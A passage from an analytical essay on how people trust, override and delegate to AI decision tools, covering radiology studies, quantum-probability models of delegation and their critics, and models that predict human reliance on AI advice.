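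Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, the final version of the small model rated the first as more likely to change beliefs 81% of the time. A baseline that used only whether the earlier answer was right scored 60%, and guessing would score 50%. The model would probably score lower on ordinary pairs, because two thirds of the test pairs came from the 1% that the selection procedure had rated most likely to change beliefs and the rest from the 1% rated least likely. The test also used the majority response from at least eight people, which is easier to predict than one person's response.

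Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations would fit eight language models. If a person used a model for any question she thought it had at least a 50% chance of answering correctly, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. If she required a 99% chance, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored best, at 0.392. They conclude that more capable models can do worse where mistakes have serious consequences, because people become too confident in them.

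The evidence for this ranking is thin. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people are about questions that the model gets wrong. The scores imply that people would give both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on such questions. The difference between the two is small, and the researchers calculated it from 500 sampled pairs. They also estimated people's beliefs with a predictive model instead of asking people about these systems directly. The results are better evidence that people expected all eight models to succeed on many questions that the models got wrong.

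A smaller test compared judgements about language models with judgements about people. Participants knew that each answer came from a human or an AI system, but not which. Their expectations matched human performance better than the models' performance. They probably expected abilities to go together as they do in people, and the models' abilities did not. They can't have been applying a special theory about AI, because they couldn't tell the AI answers from the human ones. The test covered only chemistry and simple logic problems, and only 15 people provided the human answers.

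There seems to be no direct replication of the study, but related experiments are consistent with it. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than those of a generative AI. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing contrary evidence. Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about the AI's accuracy carried over between tasks. When someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was three to four points higher.

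Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would reset their beliefs for each new task. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at one task may well be good at another, and a new user has little other evidence. Carrying a belief over is a mistake when the tasks have less in common than the user thinks. The doctor makes the same kind of mistake when she applies her 90% rule at the second hospital.

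### When reviewers suppose different reasons

A hospital trying to predict its doctors' decisions has a different problem, because doctors may disagree about what the tool responds to. Suppose two reviewers each check half of the tool's flags. One reviewer, who thinks the tool detects shadows, overrides 10% of them. The other, who thinks it reacts to any bright object on the film, overrides 50%. Statisticians measure the spread of outcomes by the variance, which for a choice between two options is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other.

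| | Rate of overriding | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Second reviewer | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Average variance within a reviewer | | 0.17 |
| Both reviewers together | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Variance due to the difference between them | | 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04 |

If the difference in their beliefs is the only reason for their different rates, it accounts for 0.04 of the total variance of 0.21, or about 19%. The hospital can remove this part of its uncertainty by finding out which reviewer has the film. The other 0.17 comes from differences between the films and any indecision by the reviewers.

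Giving both reviewers the same view of the tool might not reduce the total variance. If both then overrode 30% of the flags, the variance would still be 0.21, although knowing which reviewer handled a flag would no longer help predict the decision. If both overrode 10%, the variance would fall to 0.09, even if their shared view was false.

### How differently radiologists respond to the same tool

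Differences this large occur in practice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows 389 radiologists in an American hospital system who read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The hospital system introduced an AI tool across eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the tool detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a heat map.

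Radiologists agreed with the tool on 97% of the scans where it found no clot, but on only 84% of those it flagged. Some radiologists rejected about half of its flags, while others accepted nearly all of them, and large differences remained after years of use. Women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to override a flag. Experience had no clear relationship with how often radiologists agreed with the tool.

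Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the alerts. Radiologists who did this for about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of the flags, while those who did it for 8% and those who did it for 45% both agreed with 81%. The researchers suggest that the least engaged radiologists were bypassing the tool and the most engaged were checking it closely. If so, radiologists who work in quite different ways can override the tool at the same rate.

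The study didn't record what the radiologists believed about the tool, so it can't show how much of the variation came from different rationalisations. The radiologists may also have seen different patients or had different views about how serious it is to miss a clot. They read about 300 scans each on average, and the tool flagged only some of them, so chance may explain some of the most extreme rates.

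Experiments show that the benefits of AI also vary between experts. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how assistance affected them. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) found that ability and how well calibrated their beliefs were were better predictors among radiologists reading chest X-rays. A hospital that wants to know how its doctors will fare with a tool may therefore learn more by testing their ability and calibration than by looking at their CVs.

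### A wrong belief can make a person more predictable

Humr and colleagues' argument is weakest where it moves from conflict to unpredictable decisions, because a person with a wrong but stable rationalisation can be very easy to predict. Suppose the doctor follows a flag whenever she sees a shadow and dismisses it whenever she doesn't. A colleague who knows her rule can predict each decision from the films.

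If she learned what the tool really responded to, she would give its flags less weight and pay more attention to the patient's fever, history and earlier films. Her decisions would probably improve, but her colleague would find them harder to predict. Her false belief helps the hospital predict her decisions, even though it leaves her worse at predicting the tool.

The same could happen in the car. Suppose its system brakes when low sun dazzles the camera, and this has happened twice near a bridge. The driver is uncertain the first time. If she then concludes that the car brakes at bridges, she may switch the system off before every bridge. Although her explanation is wrong, a passenger would soon be able to predict when she will switch it off.

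The radiologists' decisions also became more predictable over time. They rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% in the second, so the variance of their decisions fell from 0.21 to about 0.11. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell whether the radiologists had learned when the tool was right or had started deferring to it too readily. Either change would make their decisions easier to predict, but only the first would be good for patients.

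People can also share a false belief, as Nisbett and Wilson's observers did. If every doctor in a hospital thinks the tool detects shadows, differences in belief add nothing to the variance of their decisions, but the doctors will tend to make the same mistakes.

This predictability lasts only as long as the belief does. According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, repeated experience does not fully correct people's misperceptions of what an AI can do, so some false beliefs may last a long time. But an obvious error can end a false belief suddenly. The predictive model in Vafa and colleagues' study estimated that people had an average probability of 0.46 of changing their beliefs after a wrong answer, compared with 0.32 after a right one. A doctor who sees the tool flag several healthy patients in a row may abandon her rule before she has another, and she may well then be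 as torn as Humr and colleagues describe.

So far, ordinary probability is enough for the calculations in bits and variances, as it was for the earlier one showing how far a doctor should trust a tool that disagrees with her. But the variance of 0.17 within the two reviewers doesn't show how much is due to differences between films and how much to indecision. A hospital could try to separate them by giving a reviewer the same film twice, some weeks apart, and counting how often her answer changed. This would work less well if giving the first answer had settled her view. Experiments are needed to show whether asking for a judgement changes later ones in ways that ordinary models can't explain. In 2025 Humr and colleagues themselves described the use of quantum probability for decisions made by people with machines as "nascent".

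## Do quantum probability models predict these decisions better?

Quantum probability is a set of rules that physicists developed to predict measurements on very small particles. Some psychologists use the same rules to model human judgement. They borrow only the mathematics and, as Humr and colleagues stress, don't assume that anything quantum happens in the brain. The rules appeal to them because measuring a particle can change it, and asking someone for a judgement may likewise create an opinion she didn't have before.

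If people respond to AI in this way, a doctor might make different decisions depending on whether the hospital first asks her if she agrees with the tool. Ordinary models can allow for that too, so quantum models are worth the extra mathematics only if they predict the change better.

### Adding up the routes to a decision

Suppose the hospital asks the doctor whether she agrees with a flag, and then whether she would delegate similar films to the tool. She can reach "delegate" by agreeing first or by disagreeing first. The law of total probability, a basic rule of ordinary probability, adds the two routes together:

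P(delegate) = P(agree) × P(delegate | agree) + P(disagree) × P(delegate | disagree)

The vertical bar means "given that". If asking her whether she agrees has no effect on her, the total should be the same when the hospital doesn't ask, because she would still have agreed or disagreed silently.

A quantum model gives each route an amplitude, a number that can be negative, and squares it to get a probability. Suppose the amplitude is 0.75 for the route through "agree" and −0.25 for the route through "disagree". If the hospital asks whether she agrees, her answer settles which route she takes, so the model squares each amplitude and then adds the results. If the hospital doesn't ask, the model adds the amplitudes and then squares the sum.

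| | Calculation | Chance that she delegates |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital asks whether she agrees | 0.75² + (−0.25)² | 62.5% |
| The hospital doesn't ask | (0.75 − 0.25)² | 25% |

The difference between the two results is called interference. While the doctor is undecided, the two routes partly cancel each other out, and answering the question stops this. Amplitudes can also be complex numbers, in which case the general formula is:

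interference = 2 × √(probability of the "agree" route × probability of the "disagree" route) × cos θ

The angle θ, called the phase, describes how much the two amplitudes reinforce or cancel each other. Its cosine ranges from −1 to 1. In the example, the cosine is −1. When it is 0, the quantum model gives the same probability as the law of total probability.

### Why the order of questions can matter

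The model can also be drawn as a diagram in which an arrow represents the person's state of mind and each question has two directions at right angles, one for "yes" and one for "no". The closer the arrow lies to a direction, the more likely that answer is, and giving the answer turns the arrow to that direction. Two questions are incompatible if their directions don't line up. As *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* explains, a person who is certain about one of two incompatible questions must be uncertain about the other.

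In the doctor example, the directions for "agree" and "delegate" are 30 degrees apart. The chance that the doctor says yes to both is about 56% if the hospital asks about agreement first and about 19% if it asks about delegation first.

The usual real-world example is a September 1997 Gallup poll of 1,002 Americans, which *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* describes. Half said whether President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and then whether Vice President Al Gore was. The other half answered in the opposite order. Clinton got 50% when his name came first and 57% when it came second. Gore got 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second, so his lead over Clinton was 18 points in the first answers but 3 points in the second.

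Humr and colleagues say that quantum models can capture this 15-point change and classical ones can't. Their claim holds only for classical models in which each person already has a fixed answer to both questions. Someone who has just called Gore honest may feel that she should be as generous to Clinton, and a classical model can represent this by letting the first answer change the probability of the second. *Quantum-Like Spatial Decision Dynamics* (2026) proposes a quantum model but acknowledges that an order effect alone does not show that people's thinking has a quantum-like structure.

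### Asking people whether they agree with an AI

Humr and Canan (2024), in *Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether giving an intermediate judgement before the final decision changes people's willingness to delegate to an AI. The participants, 43 graduate students at a school for military officers and 149 online workers, played image analysts and saw 21 pictures in which an AI had apparently labelled and counted objects. The researchers simulated the AI, made it right 48% of the time and did not tell participants how accurate it was.

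One group had to say whether they agreed with each result, while the other only had to acknowledge it. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to delegate the decision to the AI, which in the scenario meant letting it catalogue the image as marked. They had between 5 and 35 seconds for this rating and could not move on early.

Humr and Canan expected a person's own perspective in the task to be incompatible with the one she attributes to the AI. Asking whether she agrees with the AI's result would then settle her view of it and stop that view from interfering with her decision to delegate. Without the question, she would remain undecided, which would affect the rating.

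At 5 seconds, the group that gave a judgement agreed with the AI in 70.97% of cases. They then delegated in 59.66% of the cases where they had agreed and 13.89% of those where they had disagreed. By the law of total probability:

0.7097 × 0.5966 + 0.2903 × 0.1389 = 0.4637

The group that gave no judgement delegated in 41.18% of cases, 5.19 percentage points less. The table shows all seven time limits, and its last column gives the cosine that would make the quantum formula fit each difference exactly.

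| Seconds | Delegated after giving a judgement | Delegated without one | Difference | Cosine that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4637 | 0.4118 | −0.0519 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 0.6344 | 0.6097 | −0.0247 | −0.09 |
| 15 | 0.4654 | 0.4559 | −0.0095 | −0.03 |
| 20 | 0.4875 | 0.4926 | 0.0050 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.6604 | 0.6182 | −0.0422 | −0.13 |
| 30 | 0.6208 | 0.5941 | −0.0267 | −0.11 |
| 35 | 0.5581 | 0.5257 | −0.0324 | −0.13 |

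Humr and Canan describe these differences as "clear violations of total probability" and conclude that a model of such decisions needs to account for them.

### Could the differences be due to chance?

Humr and Canan don't report a significance test for the differences, but the published figures allow a rough one. At 5 seconds, the proportions in the group that gave judgements fit 248 answers exactly: 105 of 176 agreements led to delegation, as did 10 of 72 disagreements. The proportions for the other combinations of group and time limit each fit about 260 to 280 answers. That is plausible for about 96 people per group, each seeing three images at each time limit, with some answers missing.

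With that many answers, the standard error of the difference at 5 seconds is about 0.044 if every answer is independent. The 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.03, so even this difference, the largest of the seven, could easily be due to chance. The difference at 20 seconds is only one or two answers.

Six of the seven differences have the same sign, which is more suggestive, but if the signs were random, at least six would match about one time in eight. Pooling the answers gives a delegation rate of 55.7% with a judgement and 53.0% without, a difference of 2.7 percentage points (interval about −0.5 to 5.9). But each person gave about 20 of these answers, and some people delegate more readily than others. If answers from the same person had a correlation of only 0.2, the interval would widen to about −4 to 10 points. Asking people for a judgement may have made them slightly more willing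 to delegate, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

The result also depends on how Humr and Canan turned ratings into decisions. They counted a rating of 75 or more as "delegate", partly because earlier studies had found that people trusted machines that performed well 70% to 80% of the time. But the reliability people want from a machine is not the rating at which they would hand over a decision. Humr and Canan report that the differences were larger with a cut-off of 50 or 60, so they didn't choose 75 to exaggerate the effect. Even so, participants only rated how likely they were to delegate, and their answers had no consequences.

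More delegation would not have been an improvement anyway, because only 48% of the AI's results were right. The group that gave judgements agreed with about 76% of the results, so in at least 28 of every 100 answers they agreed with a wrong one.

### A free phase and its classical rival

The cosine of −0.20 reproduces the result at 5 seconds, but the quantum formula did not predict that cosine. With the routes' probabilities fixed, the formula can give any delegation rate from about 20% to 73%, depending on the phase, so it would have fitted just as well if people who gave no judgement had delegated in 30% or 60% of cases.

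A classical model can fit the same result with one free number of its own. Suppose that people who silently agree with the AI delegate 52.3% of the time, and that saying so aloud raises this to 59.7%, perhaps because they want to be consistent. If the question changes nothing else, the delegation rate without it is:

0.7097 × 0.523 + 0.2903 × 0.1389 = 0.412

*Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) shows that a classical Markov model, in which a person is always in one definite state and moves between states with certain probabilities, can reproduce any pair of results from decisions with and without an earlier judgement. The Bayesian models it considers can't produce interference, which is a difference between those two results. The data can therefore rule out that a question merely reveals an existing opinion, but not that answering it changes the person's state in a classical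 way.

Humr and Canan acknowledge that a Markov model could fit if its transition probabilities differed between the two groups. They object that these data could then no longer test the model, which is fair, but the same objection applies to a quantum model whose phase can differ between time limits.

Each approach would have to predict something it had not been fitted to. For instance, using the average cosine at the other six time limits (about −0.08), the quantum formula predicts a delegation rate of 44.3% at 5 seconds without a judgement. Subtracting the average difference at those six time limits gives 44.2%. The observed rate was 41.2%, so the quantum formula did no better than assuming that the question always has the same effect.

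One definite prediction of the simplest quantum model is that the chances of delegating after agreement and after disagreement add up to 1. This is because the model places "agree" and "disagree" at right angles, so a direction for "delegate" that lies close to one must lie far from the other. At 5 seconds the two chances add up to 0.74, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain a shortfall this large. Humr and Canan recognise that the simple model fails this test. They instead use a model with four states, such as "agree and delegate" or "agree and don't delegate", which doesn't require the two chances to add up to 1.

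### What the experiment says about mismatches

Humr and Canan say in their introduction that people have to rationalise an AI's outputs, but they tested only whether asking for a judgement affects delegation. The AI was simulated, so its results had no internal reasons, and participants did not say why they thought it had labelled an image as it did. If someone agreed that a picture showed three trucks, that did not reveal how they thought the AI had counted them, or whether they had any view about it.

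Researchers could test the effect of a mismatch by adapting the imagined hospital experiment described earlier, so that everyone sees the same labels but one group has a false belief about the AI's reasons. If a mismatch makes the two perspectives incompatible, asking for a judgement should change delegation more in that group. Humr and Canan's experiment would have given the same results whether or not a mismatch causes interference.

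### Combining quantum and classical models

Humr and Canan also modelled how delegation ratings change over time. In a Markov model of this process, the average rating rises or falls steadily and then levels off. In a quantum model it swings back and forth, which they take to represent hesitation. An open-system model combines the two. Physicists developed such models for quantum systems that interact with their surroundings, whose swings die down until they behave like ordinary ones. Humr and Canan use this equation:

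dρ/dt = −i(1 − α)[H, ρ] + αL(ρ)

Here ρ is a grid of numbers that describes the person's state, and the left side is its rate of change. The term with H produces the quantum swings, and the term with L produces the gradual classical change. The weight α sets the balance between them, from fully quantum at 0 to a Markov model at 1. The best-fitting weight was 0.21.

This weight alone doesn't show how much each part contributed, so it doesn't mean that people's thinking was 79% quantum. The other four fitted values set the speeds of the two processes, and the fitted drift was about 390 in the quantum part and 6 in the classical part. Humr and Canan also give no margin of error for the weight.

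The model's fit was also moderate. The sum of squared errors was 248 for the group that gave judgements and 274 for the other. If each figure covers the average ratings at seven time limits, the model typically missed by about 6 points on the 100-point scale. Humr and Canan call the analysis exploratory and say they had difficulty fitting the shorter time limits. They don't report how well a purely classical model with as many free parameters would have fitted the same ratings. A year later, Humr and colleagues wrote that the study had shown quantum probability to model people's behaviour better than classical models such as Markov models, but the study did not show this without that comparison.

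### Predicting how reliable people think an AI is

*A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions* (Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of model directly. Seven participants judged whether photographs of faces were real or generated by AI, and after each answer they saw what an AI had supposedly decided. The AI was a script that agreed with the participant 75% of the time, whatever the photograph showed. Participants rated its reliability from 0 to 100 after each of 20 rounds of 28 photographs.

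The researchers divided the scale into 11 levels. In their Markov model, a participant always has one definite level in mind and moves to a neighbouring level as evidence comes in. In their quantum model, all 11 levels remain possible at once, and the participant settles on one only when asked for a rating.

According to the abstract, the quantum model predicted the ratings better. But the paper presents results for only one participant, whom the researchers describe as representative, and they chose the models' settings by trial and error, without a formal fitting procedure. They report errors for three versions of the models, measured in levels of about 9 points each.

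| Version | Markov error | Quantum error |
|---|---|---|
| All starting levels equally likely | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Starting level based on the participant's early rating | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| The same, with direct jumps between the highest and lowest levels in the quantum model | 1.00 | 1.28 |

The quantum model had the smaller error in only one of the three versions, and the best version of each model had the same error. Roeder and colleagues added the jumps to represent a sudden loss of confidence when the AI disagrees. They write that the jumps improved the quantum model's predictions, but its error rose from 0.92 to 1.28.

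Roeder and colleagues argue that a single error figure hides a pattern. The ratings swung early in the experiment, which suited the quantum model, and later settled, which suited the Markov model. An open-system model would be a natural choice if many people showed the same pattern. But ratings could also swing early because participants had seen only a few of the AI's answers, then settle as the evidence accumulated. A classical model in which people give each new answer less weight as they gain experience would produce the same pattern. The researchers call their study exploratory and say they need more participants to find out how common the pattern is.

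### A prediction with no free numbers

The best evidence for quantum models comes from opinion polls, not from work with AI. The standard quantum model of two yes-or-no questions predicts that the share of people who say yes to one and no to the other will be the same whichever question comes first. The model makes this prediction, called the QQ equality, whatever its settings. In the earlier example, it predicts that 25% of doctors like her will give different answers about agreement and delegation in either order, even though switching the order changes the chance of two yeses from 56% to 19%.

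Wang, Busemeyer and colleagues, who developed the model, found that the equality held in about 70 American surveys. This is more impressive than fitting a phase because the model could have failed the test, which also answers the complaint that quantum models can fit anything. A classical model in which the first answer affects the second need not satisfy the equality, though one could be built to do so.

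Humr and Canan's experiment can't test the equality, because no participant rated delegation before saying whether they agreed. A group that answered in the opposite order would have made the test possible.

### What the critics found

*Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2015) derives a stricter test for the simplest quantum models, which represent each answer by a single direction. In these models, the angle between the two questions determines every chance of moving from one answer to another. For example, the chance that someone says yes about Gore after saying yes about Clinton must equal the chance that someone says yes about Clinton after saying yes about Gore. Both must also equal the chance that someone says no about either politician after saying no about the other.

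They applied this test to 72 data sets, 70 from national surveys and two from laboratory experiments, almost all of which the model's supporters had used themselves. The simplest quantum models failed on 65. The other seven showed no significant order effect, so an ordinary model could explain them.

This doesn't refute quantum models in general. Supporters often used the simplest version only as an illustration, and they prefer models in which an answer covers several directions. "Happy", for example, could stand for several more basic emotions. These larger models don't have to pass the stricter test, but they must still satisfy the QQ equality. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues reply that supporters should say which larger model they mean and what it rules out. They add that if complex answers are made up of basic ones, researchers could apply the stricter test to questions about the basic ones.

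A later paper, *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2016), tested one of the best-known uses of the theory. In the original experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The quantum explanation is that people first consider whether she is a feminist, and saying yes changes their mental state so that "bank teller" seems more likely than before. This explanation requires the order of the two questions to affect people's answers.

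The researchers asked the two questions separately, in both orders, in seven versions of tasks like this one. The results from all seven failed the strict test for the simplest models. In two versions, any order effect was under 10 percentage points, which the researchers treated as negligible. One version of the Linda task also clearly violated the QQ equality. When the question about her job came first, about 55% of people gave different answers to the two questions, compared with 35% when it came second. In the other six versions, the researchers could not reject the equality after correcting for multiple comparisons.

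One failure in seven experiments shows that the equality is not a general law of human judgement, though it doesn't outweigh the results from about 70 surveys. The experiments were also designed to test the theory, while most of the surveys already existed when supporters analysed them.

### When people repeat their answers

Another difficulty is that the standard quantum model can explain why people repeat their answers or why the order of questions matters, but not both at once. In *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014) point out that people usually give the same answer when asked the same question again, even with another question in between. Jerome Busemeyer, one of the main developers of quantum models of judgement, is a co-author.

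After the invented doctor says that she agrees with the flag and then that she would delegate, her state points towards "delegate", 30 degrees from "agree". If the hospital immediately asks again whether she agrees with the flag, the model gives a 25% chance that she will say no. But a real doctor would almost certainly repeat the answer she gave a moment earlier.

Supporters have responded with a broader theory of measurement from quantum physics, in which answering a question can change a person's state in other ways besides turning the arrow towards the answer. *Quantum-like cognition and decision-making in the light of quantum measurement theory* uses this theory to consider order effects, repeated answers and the QQ equality together. This may solve the problem with repeated answers. But because the theory allows more kinds of change, it rules out fewer results unless its supporters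 specify in advance which kind applies.

They also argue more generally that the same few principles cover order effects, the Linda problem and interference between judgements, while classical explanations tend to treat each one separately. Humr and colleagues make a similar complaint about classical accounts of anchoring, the tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgements towards it. A single theory would be valuable if it used the same settings across tasks. If researchers choose a new phase, more directions or another kind of measurement for each experiment, using the same mathematics doesn't give the effects a common explanation.

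### Newer tests

The more recent *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (2025), whose corresponding author is Roeder's colleague Peter Bruza, changes the equation that drives the quantum model according to how each interaction between a person and an AI went. The paper calls this a promising way to follow changes in trust. The change is sensible because an AI that has just contradicted someone should affect her differently from one that has just agreed with her. A classical model would need the same information for a fair comparison.

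*Quantum-Like Spatial Decision Dynamics* proposes a kind of test that the studies with AI have lacked. In its virtual-reality experiment, people would see cues in different orders before choosing a route. The paper specifies which classical models to compare and which results would count as failure. Researchers could run a similar test with a doctor using a triage tool. They could fit a quantum model and a classical model, each with the same number of free parameters, to half of the doctor's decisions and compare how well they predict the other half.

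## What else makes joint decisions more predictable?

A hospital can make joint decisions more predictable without knowing whether its doctors' thinking follows quantum rules. It can teach doctors where the tool fails, model how each doctor responds to its flags, change what the screen shows, or have doctors commit to a view before they see the tool's answer.

### Teaching people where the system fails

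A doctor who knows that the tool's flags are unreliable on portable films can discount those flags without knowing what causes them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how well people learn a system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong.

In their online game, objects passed along an assembly line and an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. Participants could accept the label or press a button that found the correct one. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing. The rule for defects was random, so participants couldn't judge the objects themselves. They could only earn money by learning when Marvin failed, for example that it mislabelled every small circle.

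On average, participants came closer to the best strategy as they played. One participant first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and made most of her mistakes before about round 45. People earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object instead of one, and when the objects had more features.

Irregular errors made it harder to learn when Marvin would fail. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects in one group and never outside it, participants still improved steadily. When it failed on 85% of that group and 15% of everything else, the share who made the best choice stayed close to 50%. The payments may explain part of this. Outside the group, accepting a label earned 4 cents every time if Marvin never failed there, but 1 cent on average if it failed 15% of the time (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). Participants therefore had less to gain from learning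 which group Marvin usually failed on when it also failed elsewhere. Bansal and colleagues also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

The invented X-ray tool resembles the condition that people could hardly learn. Consider the 100 films taken after the hospital began using portable scanners for healthier patients. Suppose half of the 30 shadows on portable films are pneumonia, all three shadows on other films are, and nobody without a shadow has the disease. The tool is then wrong on 60 of the 75 portable films (80%) and on three of the other 25 (12%). A doctor might take a long time to notice this pattern, but the hospital could tell her about it in a sentence. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes this kind of help, in which users are told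 how an AI performs on particular groups of cases.

The doctor can use such a description without knowing the tool's reasons, but someone has to choose the right groups. A hospital that compared error rates only by age and sex might never discover the problem with portable films. The rates also depend on the patients. On the same assumptions, the tool was wrong on 20 of the 35 portable films (57%) before the hospital changed how it used the scanners. A doctor who knew only that figure would have needed the tool's reasons to foresee the rise to 80%.

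### When an update moves the errors

People who have learned where a system fails can do worse after an update that makes it more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) examines how developers can update a system while keeping it compatible with users' expectations. It defines compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

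Suppose 20 of 100 films are portable, and the old tool is wrong on all of those and right on the other 80. The doctor has learned this, so she reads the portable films herself, getting 18 right, and accepts the tool's answer on the rest. The new version is right on every portable film but wrong on 10 of the others. Nobody tells her, so she carries on as before.

| Right answers out of 100 | Old version | New version |
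|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 80 | 90 |
| Portable films, read by the doctor | 18 | 18 |
| Other films, tool's answer accepted | 80 | 70 |
| Doctor and tool together | 98 | 88 |

The tool now gets 10 more films right, but the joint result has fallen by 10. Compatibility is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Bansal and colleagues report that this kind of loss has occurred in experiments. They recommend training the system with a penalty for new errors on cases where users have learned to trust it, though this may reduce accuracy somewhat. A hospital that can't influence the training could at least tell its doctors which films the new version gets wrong.

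### Predicting how a person will respond

Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, tried to predict people's decisions from their past behaviour. Participants judged whether patients had diabetes from six facts, such as age and blood glucose. The model starts with a score that represents the person's own view of a patient, calculated by multiplying each fact by a weight and adding up the results. An AI recommendation then moves the score:

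new score = own score + direction × AI's confidence × pull

chance of answering "diabetes" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−new score))

The direction is +1 if the AI recommends "diabetes" and −1 if it recommends "no diabetes". The pull is how strongly advice affects this person's judgment about this patient, and it is negative for someone who tends to do the opposite of what the AI recommends. In the full formula, the advice changes the weight of each fact separately, but the effect on the total is the same.

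Suppose a person's own score is −0.2, which gives her a 45% chance of answering "diabetes". The AI recommends "diabetes" with a confidence of 0.9, and the pull is 0.5. Her score rises to 0.25 and the chance to 56%, so the model predicts that she will answer "diabetes". If her own score had been −1, the chance would have risen only from 27% to 37%, and the model would have predicted that she would reject the advice.

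For people who see only an explanation, the model instead makes one prediction from the highlighted facts and another from the rest, then averages the two, weighted by how much attention the person seems to give to highlights.

Li and colleagues tested the model on 202 online workers, who each judged 30 patients. The AI was right 87% of the time. One group of 53 had no help, and their answers supplied the starting weights. For everyone else, the researchers fitted the pull to half of each person's decisions and predicted the other half. They compared the results with those of several standard statistical and machine-learning methods. The last two columns below show the probability that each method typically gave to the decisions people made, calculated from the published error scores on the assumption that they use natural logarithms. A coin toss would give 50%.

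| What participants saw | Decisions predicted correctly | Best rival | Probability given to the actual decision | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and confidence | 80.0% | 76.8% | 65% | 59% |
| Recommendation after their own answer | 82.5% | 81.2% | 66% | 64% |
| Explanation only | 71.5% | 72.8% | 57% | 58% |

Li and colleagues conclude that their model consistently beats the alternatives, but on these two measures it did worse than ordinary logistic regression when people saw only an explanation. Their model had an advantage in the other comparisons because it drew on the answers of the 53 people who had no help, while the other models were trained from scratch on about 15 decisions from each person. The researchers don't report how well a very simple rule would have done, such as predicting that people keep their first answer.

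The weak result for explanations matters most when people's explanations of a recommendation differ from the system's own reasons. In the model, a highlight redirects a person's attention, but there is no term for what the person thinks the AI was doing. The model therefore can't represent how someone would behave if they saw a highlight on blood glucose and concluded that the AI had overlooked the patient's age.

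A hospital could use such a model without knowing what its doctors believe or why the tool flags a film. But the model treats each decision separately, and people's reliance on an AI can change as they use it. In an experiment reported in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025), 47 people judged 50 short biographies with an AI's help. Their agreement with the AI and their overreliance both rose as they went on, whether they did all 50 in one sitting or spread them over ten sessions. A model fitted to a doctor's first week with the tool might therefore underestimate how often she follows it later. Li and colleagues could not have detected this, because they split each person's decisions at random, which put early and late decisions in both halves.

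Quantum models are meant to predict how asking for one judgement changes the next, while Li and colleagues try to predict a particular person's answer on a particular case.

### Relying too little or at the wrong times

A hospital that finds its doctors making too many mistakes with the tool also has to know what kind of help they need. Zhang reports that in 2024 Guo and colleagues proposed a decision-theoretic framework that separates how much people rely on an AI overall from how well they recognise when its judgement is better than their own.

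The earlier example of a doctor who disagrees with the tool on 26 of 100 films shows why this distinction is useful. The tool is right on 18 of those 26 and she is right on eight. Both are right on 72 of the other 74. The table shows the results she could get by handling the 26 films in different ways.

| How the doctor handles disagreements | Follows the tool | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks 18 at random to follow | 18 of 26 | 87 |
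| Always follows the tool | 26 of 26 | 90 |
| Follows the tool exactly when it is right | 18 of 26 | 98 |

The doctors in the first and last rows rely on the tool equally often, but their results differ by 11 films. A doctor who can't tell which disagreements the tool gets right would gain three films by always following it, which the hospital could simply instruct her to do. To gain the other eight, she would need information that helps her tell which ones it gets right, such as a description of where the tool fails.

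Calculations like these measure decisions after they have been made, without anyone needing to know the system's reasons. But they require the right answers, which a hospital may not learn for months. Zhang also cautions that Guo and colleagues' framework relies on strong, still unvalidated assumptions about how people make decisions with AI.

### Showing evidence instead of a recommendation

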